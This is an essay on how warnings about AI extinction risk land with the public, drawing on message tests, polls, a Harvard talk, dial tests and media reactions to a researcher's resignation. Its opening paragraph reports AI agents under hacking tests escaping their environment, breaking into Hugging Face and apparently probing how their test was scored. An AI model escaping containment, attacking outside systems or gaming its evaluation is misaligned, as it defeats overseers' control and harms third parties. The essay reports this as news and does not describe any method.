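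The critics' claim that nothing ever happens became harder to defend in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own, and complains that few people were ready to admit what it implied. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) He wrote that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but METR, which measures AI systems on long tasks, investigated and reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

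The attack is good evidence that companies could lose control of their agents, as some people had warned, but it is little evidence about how likely extinction is. GPT-2 is also poor evidence against the warnings of 2026, because fears of spam and fears of autonomous hacking rest on almost entirely different assumptions. But both fears were raised by AI companies describing the power of their own products, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was a senior researcher at OpenAI in 2019. These are fair reasons to want outside investigators.

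### Extinction at the bottom of the list

Campaigners who would rather open with jobs or children than with extinction cite message tests. In one, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

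Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the results section it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

This method compares messages well, but it doesn't show whether any of them works. Respondents have to pick a least compelling message every time, even if all four would have made them sign the petition. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The mental health theme scored low because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and would have ranked in the middle without it. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, though they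 would presumably have been happy to find that warnings about extinction work, since they regard it as a real danger.

They explain the result by arguing that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate growth that keeps doubling, and find it hard to engage with a danger that nobody has experienced. They think a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to most readers because people underestimate this kind of growth. They see nuclear war as different because, when Sagan was campaigning in 1983, people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. These explanations may be right, but the message test can't confirm any of them because it only recorded which messages people chose.

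### Arguments, counterarguments and a control about music

AI Impacts describes its informal poll of about 570 Americans as "small and scrappy" in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. People first stated their p(doom), here the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster if humanity developed very advanced AI. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave the probability again.

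The first answers were high, with a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11. People gave lower figures when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem reasonable.

The arguments changed people's estimates very little. In the main round, of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent left it unchanged, for an average rise of about 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a control claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, yet people rated it the third most compelling reason to think that AI threatens humanity. Either they weren't reading closely or they took "compelling" to mean something else.

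Two results matter to campaigners, if they hold up. In a first round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. A speaker who honestly gives the case against her view might therefore lower her audience's estimates, although 40 people is a very small sample and answering each counterargument might prevent this. The argument from expert opinion did worst, though campaigners use it most often in public. A reader of the post suggested that because the argument cited experts' estimate of around a 5 per cent chance of extinction, it may have pulled down anyone who had started higher.

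### An evening at Harvard

A longer and friendlier encounter seems to move people more. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who thinks worried people should say plainly what they believe, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

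The 20-point rise in the median comes partly from how the survey recorded answers. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each, so the median went from 50 to 70 when the median person moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 29 went up, six went down and 54 stayed in the same range.

People who knew little about the subject moved most. Nine of the 15 in that group went up and none went down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two went down and none went up. The groups are too small to show whether experts really react differently.

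The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so people may have given the answer that seemed expected. They had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, half the audience is missing from the results, and the speaker helped to write the paper. The question told people to assume that AI companies go largely unimpeded, unlike the questions in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers. The study is therefore weak evidence that Soares's bluntness works on the public, though it does count against the idea that bluntness immediately alienates listeners.

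### A hacking story instead of famous names

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested speeches about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July speeches tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most listeners hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer sounded like a far-fetched attempt to scare them.

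Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the speech between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the hacking story may not explain all of the improvement. But the famous names failed with conservatives, much as expert opinion failed in AI Impacts' poll. Both results cast some doubt on Soares's advice to remind doubters how many eminent people are worried.

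In the first round, people supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those measures may not need to mention extinction.

### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Summerfield's group objected to describing AI systems in human terms, and many other critics believe that such language misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after, participants answered questions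 on subjects such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether humans might lose control of it.

The choice of words made little or no difference. But a separate group of 97 people who read articles about AI catastrophe came to think worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The results on AI's effect on society were more than 100,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the central claim of most such warnings.

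Hou and colleagues measured opinions within a single session, so they couldn't have seen any effect of hearing for years that AI "wants" and "decides". Still, their result suggests that a reporter who cuts "in a scenario built to tempt it" from a story misleads readers more than one who writes that a model "schemed". The 97 people who read about catastrophe had no comparison group of their own in that analysis, but the articles on other subjects provided a partial check.

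### p(doom) on television

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, putting the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent. Researchers had been publishing similar numbers for years, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the panic that followed the posts, as millions of people found out that AI researchers routinely discuss such figures. Many of them read Hubinger's post as a public relations blunder or fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

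Axios attributes part of the shock to a difference in language. Inside a laboratory, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but other people hear a safety figure. The article asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Harari, Harris and Raskin made a similar comparison in 2023, and both have the same flaw, because an aircraft maker's figure would rest on test flights and crash records. Still, the uncertainty is not very reassuring, since few passengers would board a plane if its maker had no idea whether it would crash.

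Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, avoided the problem by giving his warning without a number. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better ways to control it, he expects them to lose control permanently, and that "most people could die". He states what the danger depends on, which a bare percentage doesn't show. He doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build such a system, so listeners can't turn his warning into a forecast of their own chances.

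Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* reported that the belief that AI will lead to extinction is a "fringe opinion" among industry experts. Taken literally, this fits the surveys, because a researcher who sees a 5 or 10 per cent chance of extinction doesn't believe it will happen. The same researchers can also be described by the statement "Half of AI researchers say 10 per cent". But somebody who has just heard about Hubinger could easily conclude from the article that experts dismiss the danger, when many of them don't.

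Coxon's post drew over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. He appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and the entertainment site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Earlier warnings had drawn much less attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that the world was in peril. A documentary on AI risk, released in March, had less impact than its director had expected.

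Coxon was blunter than Sharma and had a senior colleague's support, but he also spoke after a summer of news about AI agents getting out of control. Nobody can tell from one case which of these made the difference. His success weakens the argument of Trippenbach's group that warnings of extinction can't hold the public's attention, but the group was asking about action, which is harder to see. When Understanding AI described the aftermath, the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and no AI law seemed likely before the new year. Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her friends and told a reporter that some thought she was "the weird friend", while a few agreed with her.

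### What Americans told pollsters

Polls don't show how much Coxon changed people's minds, because many were already worried. In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In mid-September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans in another poll saw at least a moderate risk of this (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The second figure is higher, but a "moderate risk" is a weaker claim than "somewhat likely", so opinion may not have changed.

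Neither figure is a p(doom). In AI Impacts' poll, half the respondents gave a probability of 11 per cent or less, which few people would call likely. Budescu's readers took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than intended, and people may interpret "somewhat likely" just as loosely. A campaigner who reports that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity would be simplifying the public's views much as others have simplified the researchers'.

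Polls since then have asked more about policy. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

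They were about as keen for the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Witte's model of fear appeals, people who feel that way are the most likely to push a warning aside. He may not see voting as much of a remedy either, since few Americans in the survey thought either party would handle AI better than the other.
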